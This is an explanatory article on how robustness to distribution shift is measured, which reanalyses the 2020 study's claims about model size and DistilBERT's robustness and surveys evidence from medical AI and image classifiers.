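# Model size, knowledge distillation and robustness to distribution shift

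## What distribution shift is and how robustness to it is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Such shifts are common, and happen when hospitals buy new scanners, camera traps are set up in new forests, or the language of product reviews changes from one year to the next. A model is robust to a shift if it keeps most of its accuracy, but researchers measure this in several ways, which can rank the same two models in opposite orders. The choice of measure therefore matters when asking, as a 2020 study of language models did, whether larger pretrained models are more robust and whether knowledge distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, loses some of the large model's robustness.

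RAPID ICH, a program that searches CT scans of the head for bleeding inside the skull, illustrates what distribution shift can look like in practice. The US regulator's clearance for version 1.0 lists a sensitivity of 89.9% (the share of scans with a bleed that the program flags) and a specificity of 94.3% (the share of scans without one that it passes). Antulov, Kusk and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, tested that version on 844 scans from a Danish emergency department. It found 55 of the 63 bleeds, a sensitivity of 87.3%, which is close to the listed figure, but its specificity was only 74%. It raised 203 false alarms, compared with the roughly 45 expected from the listed specificity, and classified 633 of the 844 scans correctly. A first-year radiology resident who read the same scans reached a sensitivity of 95.2%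 and a specificity of 90.8%, so the scans were not impossibly hard to read.

In many of the false alarms, the program mistook thickened membrane around the brain (71 scans) or calcium deposits (58 scans) for blood. Such deposits become more common with age, and the median patient was 67. In two earlier validation studies, about half the scans showed a bleed, compared with 7.5% at the Danish hospital. The maker does not fully disclose its training data, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the drop comes from distribution shift. The study also covers only one hospital, one scanner and a version of the program that the maker has since replaced.

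### Familiar data, shifted data and shortcuts

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* describes a model trained to grade a diabetic eye disease on a collection of retinal photographs called APTOS. The model detected 92.7% of the cases that needed a specialist in held-out APTOS photographs, which are ID, but 35.0% in a different collection, Messidor-2, which is OOD. Recalibrating the model with labels from Messidor-2 recovered only part of the loss.

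A model's OOD accuracy depends on where it is tested, so calling it "robust" means little without specifying the shift. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gathered outside tests of a sepsis predictor from Epic, a large American vendor of hospital records software. The tests measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who has the condition above one who does not; random guessing scores 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the pooled result from outside tests was 0.65, and single sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. An updated version does better, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 across four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, though it also varies considerably between institutions.

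A common cause of a drop is that the model has learned a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation, which is a feature that goes with the label in the training data but does not determine it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows and camels. If the cows in the training photographs usually stand on grass and the camels on sand, a model can score well by recognizing the ground. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists other shortcuts researchers have found, including image textures, rare words in text and clinical rules of thumb in medical records.

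Whether a shortcut hurts depends on what changes between training and use. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of shift, both involving features that do not determine the label, such as an airplane's color or whether it is flying or parked. In diversity shift, some of these features appear only in the training data or only in the test data, as when a model trained on photographs and paintings is tested on cartoons. In correlation shift, a feature appears in both, but its link to the label changes. The standard example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, where color goes with the label one way in training and the opposite way in the test.

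Ye and colleagues also put numbers on the two. Write p for probabilities in the training data and q for probabilities in the test data, z for a feature that does not determine the label, and y for the label. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over features found in only one dataset

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over features found in both

Diversity shift and correlation shift both run from 0 to 1. The square root in correlation shift gives little weight to features that are very rare in one of the datasets. In an invented example, digits have one of two labels and one of two colors, and each color appears on half the digits in both datasets. Of the red digits, 80% have label 1 in training and 20% do in the test, and these percentages are reversed for green. Each color contributes 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6 to the sum, so the correlation shift is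 half of 1.2, or 0.6. The diversity shift is zero because neither color is new.

Real datasets often mix both kinds of shift, sometimes when no difference is visible. ImageNet is a standard collection of labeled photographs, and ImageNet-V2 is a test set that other researchers built later by following the original procedure. The pictures look alike, but models do worse on the newer set, and Ye and colleagues estimate a non-trivial amount of correlation shift between the two.

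Pretraining, which is training on a large general dataset, makes the terms ID and OOD less precise. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Fine-tuning is further training on the task at hand. The paper also tested ImageNet networks zero-shot, meaning without any training on CIFAR-10, and allowed only answers that matched the ten classes. In both cases, it used "ID" for the task's own dataset, here CIFAR-10, whatever other data a network had been pretrained on. This report follows that usual convention, so an "OOD" test set may differ less from a pretrained model's training data than the name suggests.

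### Gap, OOD accuracy and worst-group accuracy

The simplest measure is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, the share of correct answers on the shifted data. The gap is in-distribution (ID) accuracy minus OOD accuracy. Quoting the gap as if it were robustness itself is common but risky, because a model that guesses at random on both datasets has a gap of zero.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group in the test set where it does worst. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as one combination of a shortcut feature and a label, so cows and camels on grass and sand make four groups. Suppose a test set has 450 cows on grass, 450 camels on sand, 50 cows on sand and 50 camels on grass. A model that classifies the pictures by the ground alone gets 90% of them right, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. A model that recognizes the animals themselves 85% of the time in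 every group has lower average accuracy, but it is much safer to use on a new farm, where the mix of animals and ground may be different.

Groups don't have to involve a known shortcut. In FMoW, a satellite-image task that Miller and colleagues used, the groups are regions of the world, and the score is accuracy in the region where the model does worst.

### The line, and effective robustness

None of these measures accounts for the fact that models with higher ID accuracy usually have higher OOD accuracy as well. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on several sets of unaltered images collected differently from ImageNet's. They plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy and fitted a line to the 78 models with ordinary training. On ImageNet-V2, the points fell almost exactly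 on the line (r², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 1.00). On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual scenes, r² was 0.95.

Miller and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in over 3,000 trained models. For CIFAR-10 and a later reproduction of it, r² was 0.997 across 1,060 models. For the satellite images it was 0.984. Old methods such as nearest neighbors and logistic regression fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of ID training data moved it along the line but not off it. In these tests, among models trained from scratch on the same data, changing a model's size improved OOD accuracy no more than the change in ID accuracy predicted.

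The line is straight only after both axes are rescaled. With raw accuracies, it bends near the top because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Miller and colleagues rescale with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Taori and colleagues use the similar logit function, log(a / (1 − a)), where a is the accuracy.

Why should there be a line at all? Miller and colleagues offer a toy model. Take two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions, with centers at μ and −μ and spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖). Now let the shift multiply the centers by α, push them a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by γ. Accuracy becomes Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / γσ‖θ‖). In high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the term with Δ almost vanishes, and what remains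 is

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)

The slope α/γ depends only on the shift, so every such classifier falls on the same line. This argument requires θ to be independent of Δ, but pretraining data may contain information about the shift, which could put a pretrained model above the line. In practice, only some pretrained models are above it. Fine-tuned ImageNet networks stayed on the line for CIFAR-10 and satellite images but followed a different line on wildlife camera photographs.

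Taori and colleagues built their measure on this pattern:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from ID accuracy

A model on the line scores zero regardless of its accuracy. The following invented example gives figures for two models, A and B, in percentage points.

| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap | Line predicts | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
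| A | 80 | 68 | 12 | 65 | +3 |
| B | 90 | 77 | 13 | 78 | −1 |

Model A has the smaller gap and higher effective robustness, but model B is nine points more accurate on the shifted data. Taori and colleagues discuss a similar pair and call the model with the smaller drop more robust. That is a reasonable definition, but B is still the better choice for use on the shifted data.

The example also shows why a shrinking gap is weak evidence of greater robustness. A model exactly on this line has a gap of 15 points at 80% ID accuracy and 12 points at 90%. If a lab makes its model bigger and the gap falls from 15 to 12 points, the model may only have moved along the line to higher ID accuracy.

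Effective robustness has the opposite weakness, because it can rise while a model's OOD accuracy falls. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with relative robustness, the OOD accuracy of a model with some intervention minus that of the same model without it. They tested networks that had gone through adversarial training, which prepares a model for tiny input changes meant to fool it. On a test of consistency across neighboring video frames, these networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but their relative robustness, averaged over networks of one common design (ResNet-50), was −8.5 points. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), who also use effective robustness, warn in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* that a model can have high effective robustness and low OOD accuracy.

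### When the line fails

Effective robustness is only a reliable measure when the line it is based on fits well. Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models Out Of Line* that the slope and intercept differ between pairs of datasets, so researchers have to fit a new line for each pair. For some shifts, no line fits well. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides for detecting breast cancer, the OOD slides come from a hospital that is absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on those slides. The fit is also poor when plain Gaussian noise is added to CIFAR-10 images (r² of 0.44), but it is much better when the noise has the same covariance as the images (0.93), which is consistent with the toy model.

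ID and OOD accuracy can also be negatively correlated. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets where higher OOD accuracy sometimes came with lower ID accuracy. Choosing models by ID accuracy on such data will miss the ones with the highest OOD accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

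Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pose a more general challenge in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, arguing that the line is often an artifact of averaging over very different OOD examples. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, they trained thousands of models and looked for the OOD examples that the models with the best ID accuracy tended to get wrong. A search like that will find some such examples in any large test set. The finding is meaningful because the examples form subsets with recognizable common content, and the line does not hold on those subsets.

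*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular test sets show a close linear relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy because they contain no harmful shift in shortcuts. If that is right, this relationship is weak evidence that shortcuts are harmless in general. OOD accuracy and worst-group accuracy are safer measures for tests that deliberately break a shortcut.

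### What distillation does, and what it might harm

In knowledge distillation, a small model, the student, learns to reproduce the outputs or internal features of another model, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) set out the version that most later work starts from. It uses the teacher's outputs because a classifier gives every class a probability, and the small probabilities contain information that a plain label leaves out. For example, a classifier is very unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is much more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot.

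The trouble is that a confident teacher's small probabilities are too close to zero to affect training. Hinton and colleagues soften them with a temperature T. A network produces a raw score zᵢ for each class i, and turns the scores into probabilities by

probability of class i = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

In normal use T is 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 8, 3 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.03%. At T = 4 they are about 70%, 20% and 10%. The order is the same, but the probabilities of the wrong answers are now large enough for the student to learn from them.

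The student minimizes a weighted sum, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ShiftKD*, also take as their starting point. With the temperature written out, it is

loss = (1 − w) · CE(y, s) + w · T² · KL(t_T ‖ s_T)

Here y is the true label, s and t are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and the subscript T marks probabilities at the raised temperature. The first term, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the student's probability for the true label, so it is small when the student gives the true label a high probability. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ tᵢ · log(tᵢ/sᵢ), which is zero when student and teacher agree on every class and grows as they diverge. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher counts relative to the labels. The factor T² offsets the effect of softening, which scales the second term's gradients by about 1/T². Some methods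 add a further term that makes the student match the teacher's internal features.

Both terms use only the examples in the student's training set. The loss does not measure whether the student agrees with its teacher on other inputs, so experiments are needed to find out whether it does under shift. Hinton and colleagues found early encouraging evidence when they removed every 3 from the data they used to train a student on handwritten digits. After they corrected one bias term, the student still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. The teacher had trained on 3s, though, so this was an easier test than a shift that is new to both models.

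"Distillation harms robustness" can mean two things. It may mean that the student does worse under shift than its teacher, or that it does worse than a same-size baseline, a model as small as the student but trained without a teacher. Hinton and colleagues ran all three networks on familiar digits. The large teacher made 67 errors, the student 74, and a network of the student's size without a teacher 146. So the student was slightly worse than one and much better than the other. (The baseline had no other regularization, which flatters distillation somewhat.)

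The same arithmetic applies under shift. Suppose, again inventing numbers, that a teacher scores 90 ID and 78 OOD, its student 86 and 72, and a same-size baseline 84 and 68. Then

student − teacher = (baseline − teacher) + (student − baseline)

or, in OOD accuracy, −6 = −10 + 4. Being small costs ten points and distillation wins back four. Effective robustness gives a third reading. The line from the earlier example, fitted on the logit scale, predicts about 72 for a model with 86% ID accuracy, so the student sits on the line, and its loss against the teacher is what its lower ID accuracy would lead one to expect.

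The first comparison is the right one for a company deciding whether to replace a large model with a distilled one. To learn what distillation itself does, researchers need the baseline, ideally with the same architecture, pretraining and data as the student. If they test only the teacher and the student, they get only the −6, and distillation will appear to have harmed a student that it helped.

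## The 2020 language study that reported both effects

The claims that larger language models are no more robust and that distillation reduces robustness both go back to one short conference paper, *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020). In it, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues compared thirteen language models on seven datasets. They mainly tested whether pretraining improves the robustness of transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, and found that it does. The claims about size and distillation were side findings, covered in a single paragraph and based on two charts.

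The paper's appendix contains much fuller tables, so readers can check both claims. The claim about size is true of the gap but mostly false of OOD accuracy. The claim about distillation mostly reflects one test set being harder than another.

### Seven datasets and thirteen models

To create distribution shifts, the researchers either split a dataset by a recorded property, such as the type of restaurant reviewed, or paired datasets that share a task but contain different kinds of text.

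| Data | Task | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 and IMDb | Is a movie review positive or negative? | Short expert reviews to long amateur ones, and the reverse |
| Yelp | Is a restaurant review positive or negative? | Between American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants |
| Amazon | How many stars did the reviewer give? | Between five kinds of clothing, music and movies |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are two sentences? | Between two news sources, and between two sources of captions |
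| ReCoRD | What is the answer to a question about a news article? | Between CNN and the Daily Mail |
| MNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | Telephone conversations to letters, and to face-to-face conversations |

Most scores are accuracies in percent. The ReCoRD score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one, and the STS-B score is the correlation between the model's similarity ratings and the reference ratings, multiplied by 100. Nobody altered the test texts to mislead the models. Unlike later tests of distilled language models, none of these tests was designed to make a known shortcut fail.

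Eight of the models are older types. The simplest is a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Six others start from word2vec or GloVe, which turn each word into a fixed list of numbers. They then average the words, run a convolutional network over short stretches of text, or use an LSTM, a network that reads one word at a time and retains information from earlier words. The eighth, DocQA, only does reading comprehension.

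The other five are Transformers trained on large amounts of general text, mainly by predicting hidden words. BERT Base has about 110 million parameters and BERT Large about 340 million. The version of RoBERTa used here is about as big as BERT Large but was trained on more text. ALBERT is a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer. DistilBERT has about 66 million parameters and was distilled from BERT Base. The researchers fine-tuned all five on each task and did not adapt them to the shifted data.

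### Pretrained Transformers lost less under shift

On captions, the LSTM with word2vec scored 75.7 on familiar data (descriptions of photographs) and 38.3 on shifted data (descriptions of videos). BERT Base scored 91.8 and 89.5, respectively, and RoBERTa scored 94.2 and 94.3.

Those Transformers were also much better on the familiar data, which could explain part of the difference. On movie reviews, two of the models had almost equal ID accuracy. After training on IMDb, the LSTM with GloVe scored 91.3% on IMDb and BERT Base scored 91.8%. On SST-2, the LSTM scored 79.9% and BERT Base 87.6%. Half a point of ID accuracy could hardly account for a lead of nearly eight points. The table contains too few models to fit a reliable line and calculate effective robustness, but effective robustness is meant to capture this kind of difference.

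Why pretraining helps is less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of pretraining text, its amount, and the method of learning from unlabeled text may all matter. The amount cannot be the whole explanation, because GloVe's word representations come from roughly 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while BERT learned from roughly 3 billion.

Some of the shifts were too mild to reveal much. On the Yelp reviews, even the convolutional network with word2vec lost at most 2.6 points when the type of restaurant changed. The Amazon reviews covered a wider range of shifts. BERT Base held up well between men's, women's and baby clothing, but did poorly when moved from baby clothing to music.

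In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) looked for OOD tests that had become too easy. They counted a test as too easy if at least one fine-tuned model scored above 90% on familiar data and lost no more than three points on the shifted data. Fourteen commonly used pairs of training and test data met this criterion. RoBERTa's result from SST-2 to IMDb in the 2020 study, a drop from 95.6% to 92.8%, would already have met it. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes BOSS, one of the newer benchmarks designed to be harder, which covers five language tasks with three OOD datasets each.

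Pretraining also does not protect against every kind of bad data. Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022), in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, took ten of the same models and flipped some of the labels in their training data. With 30% of the labels flipped, BERT Base fell from 91.4% to 80.4%, while the LSTM with word2vec fell only from 86.3% to 82.9%. BERT Large and RoBERTa each lost about six points, more than the LSTM, but at about 88% they were still more accurate. Label noise is a different problem from the shifts in the 2020 study, but here too, ranking models by the size of their drop can mislead.

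### Larger BERT models had larger gaps but usually higher accuracy

The chart behind the claim about size covers only one shift, from SST-2 to IMDb. Hendrycks and colleagues plot the gap for two sizes of BERT and four of ALBERT, and the larger models do not have smaller gaps. They say that larger models do reduce the gap in computer vision. The appendix has no figures for ALBERT, but it compares the two BERT models and RoBERTa on many more shifts. The table below gives each model's score on the shifted data, with the gap in brackets. A negative gap means the model did better on the shifted data.

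| Training data → test data | BERT Base | BERT Large | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 (4.4) | 88.3 (5.3) | 92.8 (2.8) |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 87.6 (4.3) | 88.6 (4.3) | 91.0 (3.4) |
| Images → MSRvid (captions) | 89.5 (2.3) | 90.5 (2.3) | 94.3 (−0.1) |
| MSRvid → Images (captions) | 85.8 (6.6) | 86.8 (7.1) | 90.4 (4.6) |
| Headlines → MSRpar (news) | 69.9 (17.1) | 63.6 (24.7) | 75.5 (15.8) |
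| MSRpar → Headlines (news) | 73.0 (5.8) | 71.7 (9.9) | 83.9 (2.9) |
| CNN → Daily Mail | 46.7 (6.6) | 59.8 (7.4) | 72.2 (−0.7) |
| Daily Mail → CNN | 51.8 (−3.6) | 65.5 (−4.3) | 73.0 (0.0) |
| Telephone → Letters | 82.3 (−0.9) | 85.1 (−1.0) | 90.0 (−0.4) |
| Telephone → Face-to-Face | 80.8 (0.7) | 83.2 (0.8) | 89.4 (0.2) |

The claim is well supported as a statement about the gap. BERT Base loses accuracy in eight of these ten tests, and BERT Large loses at least as much in all eight.

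BERT Large, however, has higher OOD accuracy than BERT Base in eight of the ten tests. On the shift in the chart, from SST-2 to IMDb, its gap is 0.9 points larger than BERT Base's, but it is still 0.8 points more accurate on IMDb because it led by 1.7 points on SST-2. On ReCoRD, it leads BERT Base by 14.0 points on CNN articles and by 13.1 on Daily Mail articles, so the larger model is the better choice for the Daily Mail. The claim in the paper's introduction that pretraining larger models "does not seem to improve OOD generalization" is therefore too strong, at least if that means accuracy on new data.

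The two exceptions are both in the similarity task on news text. When trained on headlines and tested on MSRpar, BERT Large scores 63.6 and BERT Base 69.9, although BERT Large scores slightly higher on headlines. This gap is hard to interpret because the table gives one score per model and doesn't show how much scores vary between training runs. On Yelp, which the table above leaves out, BERT Large and BERT Base are nearly tied, averaging 90.9% and 90.5% over the twelve shifts between types of restaurant.

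A later and much larger comparison also suggests that size usually raises OOD accuracy along with ID accuracy. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) plotted scores on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles, against average scores on 15 other question-answering datasets. Many models of different sizes and designs followed a consistent trend. If BERT Large is on the same trend as BERT Base, it is more accurate on shifted data but has no greater effective robustness.

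RoBERTa has the highest score in all ten rows, and its gap is smaller than either BERT model's in every test where BERT Base loses accuracy. RoBERTa is about the same size as BERT Large, so something other than size must explain the difference between them. Hendrycks and colleagues credit RoBERTa's larger and more varied pretraining data. That is plausible, but RoBERTa's makers also changed other parts of the training, and the study has no model that differs from BERT Large only in its pretraining data.

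*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) tested models on new questions about New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. It found that models trained on additional datasets were more robust than models trained on SQuAD alone. The extra data was used when the models learned the task, so the finding supports the value of varied data in general more than the explanation for RoBERTa.

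### DistilBERT's large drop mostly reflects a harder test

DistilBERT learned from its teacher during pretraining. Hendrycks and colleagues then fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, without a teacher, so they tested distillation during pretraining rather than distillation on the task itself.

The 2020 study cites the ReCoRD chart as evidence that distillation can reduce robustness. When trained on CNN articles, DistilBERT scores 45.0 on CNN and 34.8 on the Daily Mail. Its drop of 10.2 points, compared with 6.6 for BERT Base, looks like a clear loss of robustness.

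But the Daily Mail questions are harder, even for models trained on Daily Mail articles. DistilBERT scores 45.0 when trained and tested on CNN but only 36.7 when trained and tested on the Daily Mail, although neither case involves a shift. Every other model in the table except RoBERTa shows the same pattern, and the paper's caption suggests that the two test sets differ in difficulty. A drop from CNN to the Daily Mail therefore combines the effects of an unfamiliar newspaper and harder questions.

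The full table makes it possible to separate the two, because the researchers also trained each model on the Daily Mail. The following arithmetic uses their published scores, but they did not carry out this analysis.

| Model and training data | Score on CNN test | Score on Daily Mail test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT, trained on CNN | 45.0 | 34.8 |
| DistilBERT, trained on Daily Mail | 43.9 | 36.7 |
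| BERT Base, trained on CNN | 53.2 | 46.7 |
| BERT Base, trained on Daily Mail | 51.8 | 48.2 |

The gap that the paper reports is the difference between scores in the same row. Comparing scores in the same column keeps the test questions the same and changes only the training source. On the Daily Mail test, DistilBERT loses 1.9 points when trained on the other news source, and BERT Base loses 1.5. On the CNN test, DistilBERT loses 1.1 and BERT Base 1.4. Averaged over the two tests, each model loses about 1.5 points, so the difference between student and teacher almost disappears.

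The connection between the two ways of reading the table is exact. Write A(s, t) for the score of a model trained on source s and tested on source t, with C for CNN and D for the Daily Mail. Then

A(C, C) − A(C, D) = [A(C, C) − A(D, D)] + [A(D, D) − A(C, D)]

The left side is the gap, the first bracket compares two scores without any shift, and the second is the loss from training on a different source than the test data. This gives 10.2 = 8.3 + 1.9 for DistilBERT and 6.5 = 5.0 + 1.5 for BERT Base (the paper reports a gap of 6.6 because of rounding). So about nine-tenths of the difference between the two models' gaps comes from the first bracket, which involves no shift.

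The paper's comparison would have favored the student if it had been run in the other direction. When trained on the Daily Mail and tested on CNN, DistilBERT gains 7.2 points and BERT Base gains 3.6.

DistilBERT still trails BERT Base on the Daily Mail, by 11.9 points when both train on CNN and by 11.5 when both train on the Daily Mail. This is therefore a general weakness at reading comprehension that the shift barely changes. The CNN and Daily Mail training sets may differ in size or quality, which limits the comparison, but any such difference applies to both models, so it is unlikely to hide a large effect of distillation.

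The claim about size holds up better after the same correction. On the IMDb test, training on SST-2 instead of IMDb lowers BERT Base's score by 4.3 points and BERT Large's by 4.6. On the SST-2 test, training on IMDb instead lowers their scores by 4.3 and 5.0 points. On MSRpar, training on headlines lowers BERT Base's score by 8.9 points and BERT Large's by 18.0, so a harder test does not explain the larger model's bad result there.

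### On other tasks the evidence on DistilBERT is mixed

The appendix also gives DistilBERT's scores on MNLI and Yelp, but not on the movie reviews or the similarity task. MNLI provides the better evidence that distillation reduces robustness. After training on telephone conversations, DistilBERT drops 1.9 points on letters, from 77.5% to 75.6%, while BERT Base gains 0.9, from 81.4% to 82.3%. BERT Large and RoBERTa also gain slightly, so the letters do not seem to be harder in general. On face-to-face conversations, DistilBERT loses 1.4 points and BERT Base loses 0.7. The researchers did not report results for models trained on letters, so the correction that was possible for ReCoRD cannot be made here. DistilBERT's change in score is worse than BERT Base's by 2.8 points on letters and 0.7 on face-to-face conversations, which is suggestive but small.

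On Yelp, by contrast, DistilBERT beats its teacher, BERT Base, in ten of the twelve shifts between types of restaurant, ties in one and loses in one. It averages 91.6% on the shifted reviews, compared with 90.5% for BERT Base, even though it is slightly less accurate on familiar ones (91.1% against 91.3%). This is also weak evidence. Nearly all the Yelp scores are multiples of 0.2, which suggests test sets of about 500 reviews. With that many reviews, a score near 90% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The twelve comparisons also share four test sets, so they are not independent.

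### Detecting inputs that do not belong

A model can also handle unfamiliar data by detecting inputs it should not classify. If a movie-review classifier receives a post about motorcycles, neither "positive" nor "negative" is a useful output, and a system could pass the post to a person instead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this ability OOD detection and tested it separately from accuracy.

Their method uses the model's own confidence. A classifier assigns a probability p(y | x) to each label y for an input x, and the anomaly score is

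anomaly score = −max_y p(y | x)

A review that the model labels positive with 99% probability scores −0.99, and one it labels positive with 55% probability scores −0.55, so the second is more suspicious. The researchers trained models on SST-2 and then mixed in text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts and sentences from translation datasets.

They report the false alarm rate at 95% recall, which is the share of ordinary movie reviews that the detector flags by mistake when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the foreign texts. Random guessing would flag 95% of the reviews. The LSTM with word2vec averaged 92.2%, hardly better than chance, and when the foreign texts were newsgroup posts, several of the older models flagged every review.

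| Model | False alarm rate (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DistilBERT | 42.5 | 83.1 |
| BERT Base | 33.0 | 88.1 |
| BERT Large | 30.5 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 43.0 | 88.7 |

DistilBERT raises more false alarms than BERT Base on all five datasets. But RoBERTa, the most accurate of these models on most of the shifted data, has an even higher average false alarm rate. A high false alarm rate is therefore a poor guide to a model's accuracy under shift.

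DistilBERT and RoBERTa differ in AUROC, which here is the probability that a foreign text gets a higher anomaly score than a movie review. The false alarm rate depends on a single threshold that has to be strict enough to catch nearly all the foreign texts, so a few foreign texts with very confident predictions can raise it sharply. AUROC takes all thresholds into account, and RoBERTa has the best average. DistilBERT has a lower AUROC than BERT Base on all five datasets. This is the most consistent sign in the study that the student is worse than its teacher on unfamiliar inputs, although it concerns the student's confidence and not its accuracy.

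### No same-size baseline, and a citation that does not fit

DistilBERT does worse than BERT Base in some cases, such as on MNLI and in detection, but the study cannot show whether distillation is the cause because it includes no undistilled model of the same size. The smallest ALBERT has no teacher and fewer parameters than DistilBERT, but it has a different design and appears only in the SST-2 to IMDb chart, which does not include DistilBERT.

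Hendrycks and colleagues present their finding as consistent with earlier work on images, and cite Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. That paper introduced ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with 15 kinds of damage to the pictures, such as blur, snow and digital noise, each at five levels of severity. A short passage on smaller models reports results for CondenseNet, a network that is small because its makers removed many of its connections. The paper contains no distillation experiment, and the CondenseNet results are not evidence about distillation, which is a different way of getting a smaller model.

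The CondenseNet result is also weak evidence about size. Hendrycks and Dietterich score networks by mean corruption error, which is the error on damaged pictures relative to that of AlexNet, an older network that scores 100 by definition, so lower is better. The CondenseNet had an error of 26.3% on clean pictures and a corruption score of 80.8. A smaller version was worse on both, at 28.9% and 84.6. They describe the first CondenseNet as slightly less robust than larger models of similar accuracy. This is true compared with DenseNet-121 (25.6% and 73.4), but VGG-19 with batch normalization (25.8% and 81.6), a far larger network, had a slightly worse corruption score than the CondenseNet.

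The same paper gives better support for the claim that larger image models have smaller gaps. Its second score, relative corruption error, measures only the rise in error from clean to damaged pictures. This score fell from 92.8 for DenseNet-121 to 84.6 for the larger DenseNet-161, and from 88.6 for ResNeXt-50 to 80.1 for ResNeXt-101. The older ResNet family did not follow the pattern. ResNet-50 made fewer errors on damaged pictures than the smaller ResNet-18, but its relative score was slightly worse (105.0 versus 103.9). The 2020 study's contrast between language and vision was therefore less sharp than it seemed, because a larger image model could also be more accurate on shifted data without having a smaller gap.

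## Image models: size, training data and fine-tuning

The best evidence that larger models cope better with distribution shift comes from image classifiers. In 2021, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues reported in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* that larger models with more pretraining data did disproportionately better on shifted images, while their accuracy on ImageNet rose only marginally. But larger image models usually come with more training data, and in experiments that vary one factor at a time, much of the improvement comes from the data and the training method. Fine-tuning can undo much of the benefit.

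### Larger models with more data

Djolonga and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times as wide. They pretrained both on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, varying the number of images from 1 million to 13 million and the number of training steps from 112,000 to 1.12 million. They then fine-tuned each network on ImageNet and tested it on several datasets with distribution shifts, including ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet, the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that ResNets misclassify.

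The results are relative reductions in error, so a fall from 50% to 40% counts as 20%. Increasing the amount of data and training from the lowest level to the highest removed 20–30% of the larger network's errors on most of the shifted test sets. Replacing ResNet-50 with the larger network removed 5–20% of errors, and the benefit was generally greater with more pretraining data. With a smaller pretraining set, long training could make the larger network worse, probably because it overfitted.

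Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) similarly concluded in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Vision Models on Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that models and datasets have to grow together to improve OOD accuracy. They also found that fine-tuning needs a small learning rate (small changes to the weights at each step) and that some methods that raise ID accuracy lead to poor OOD accuracy.

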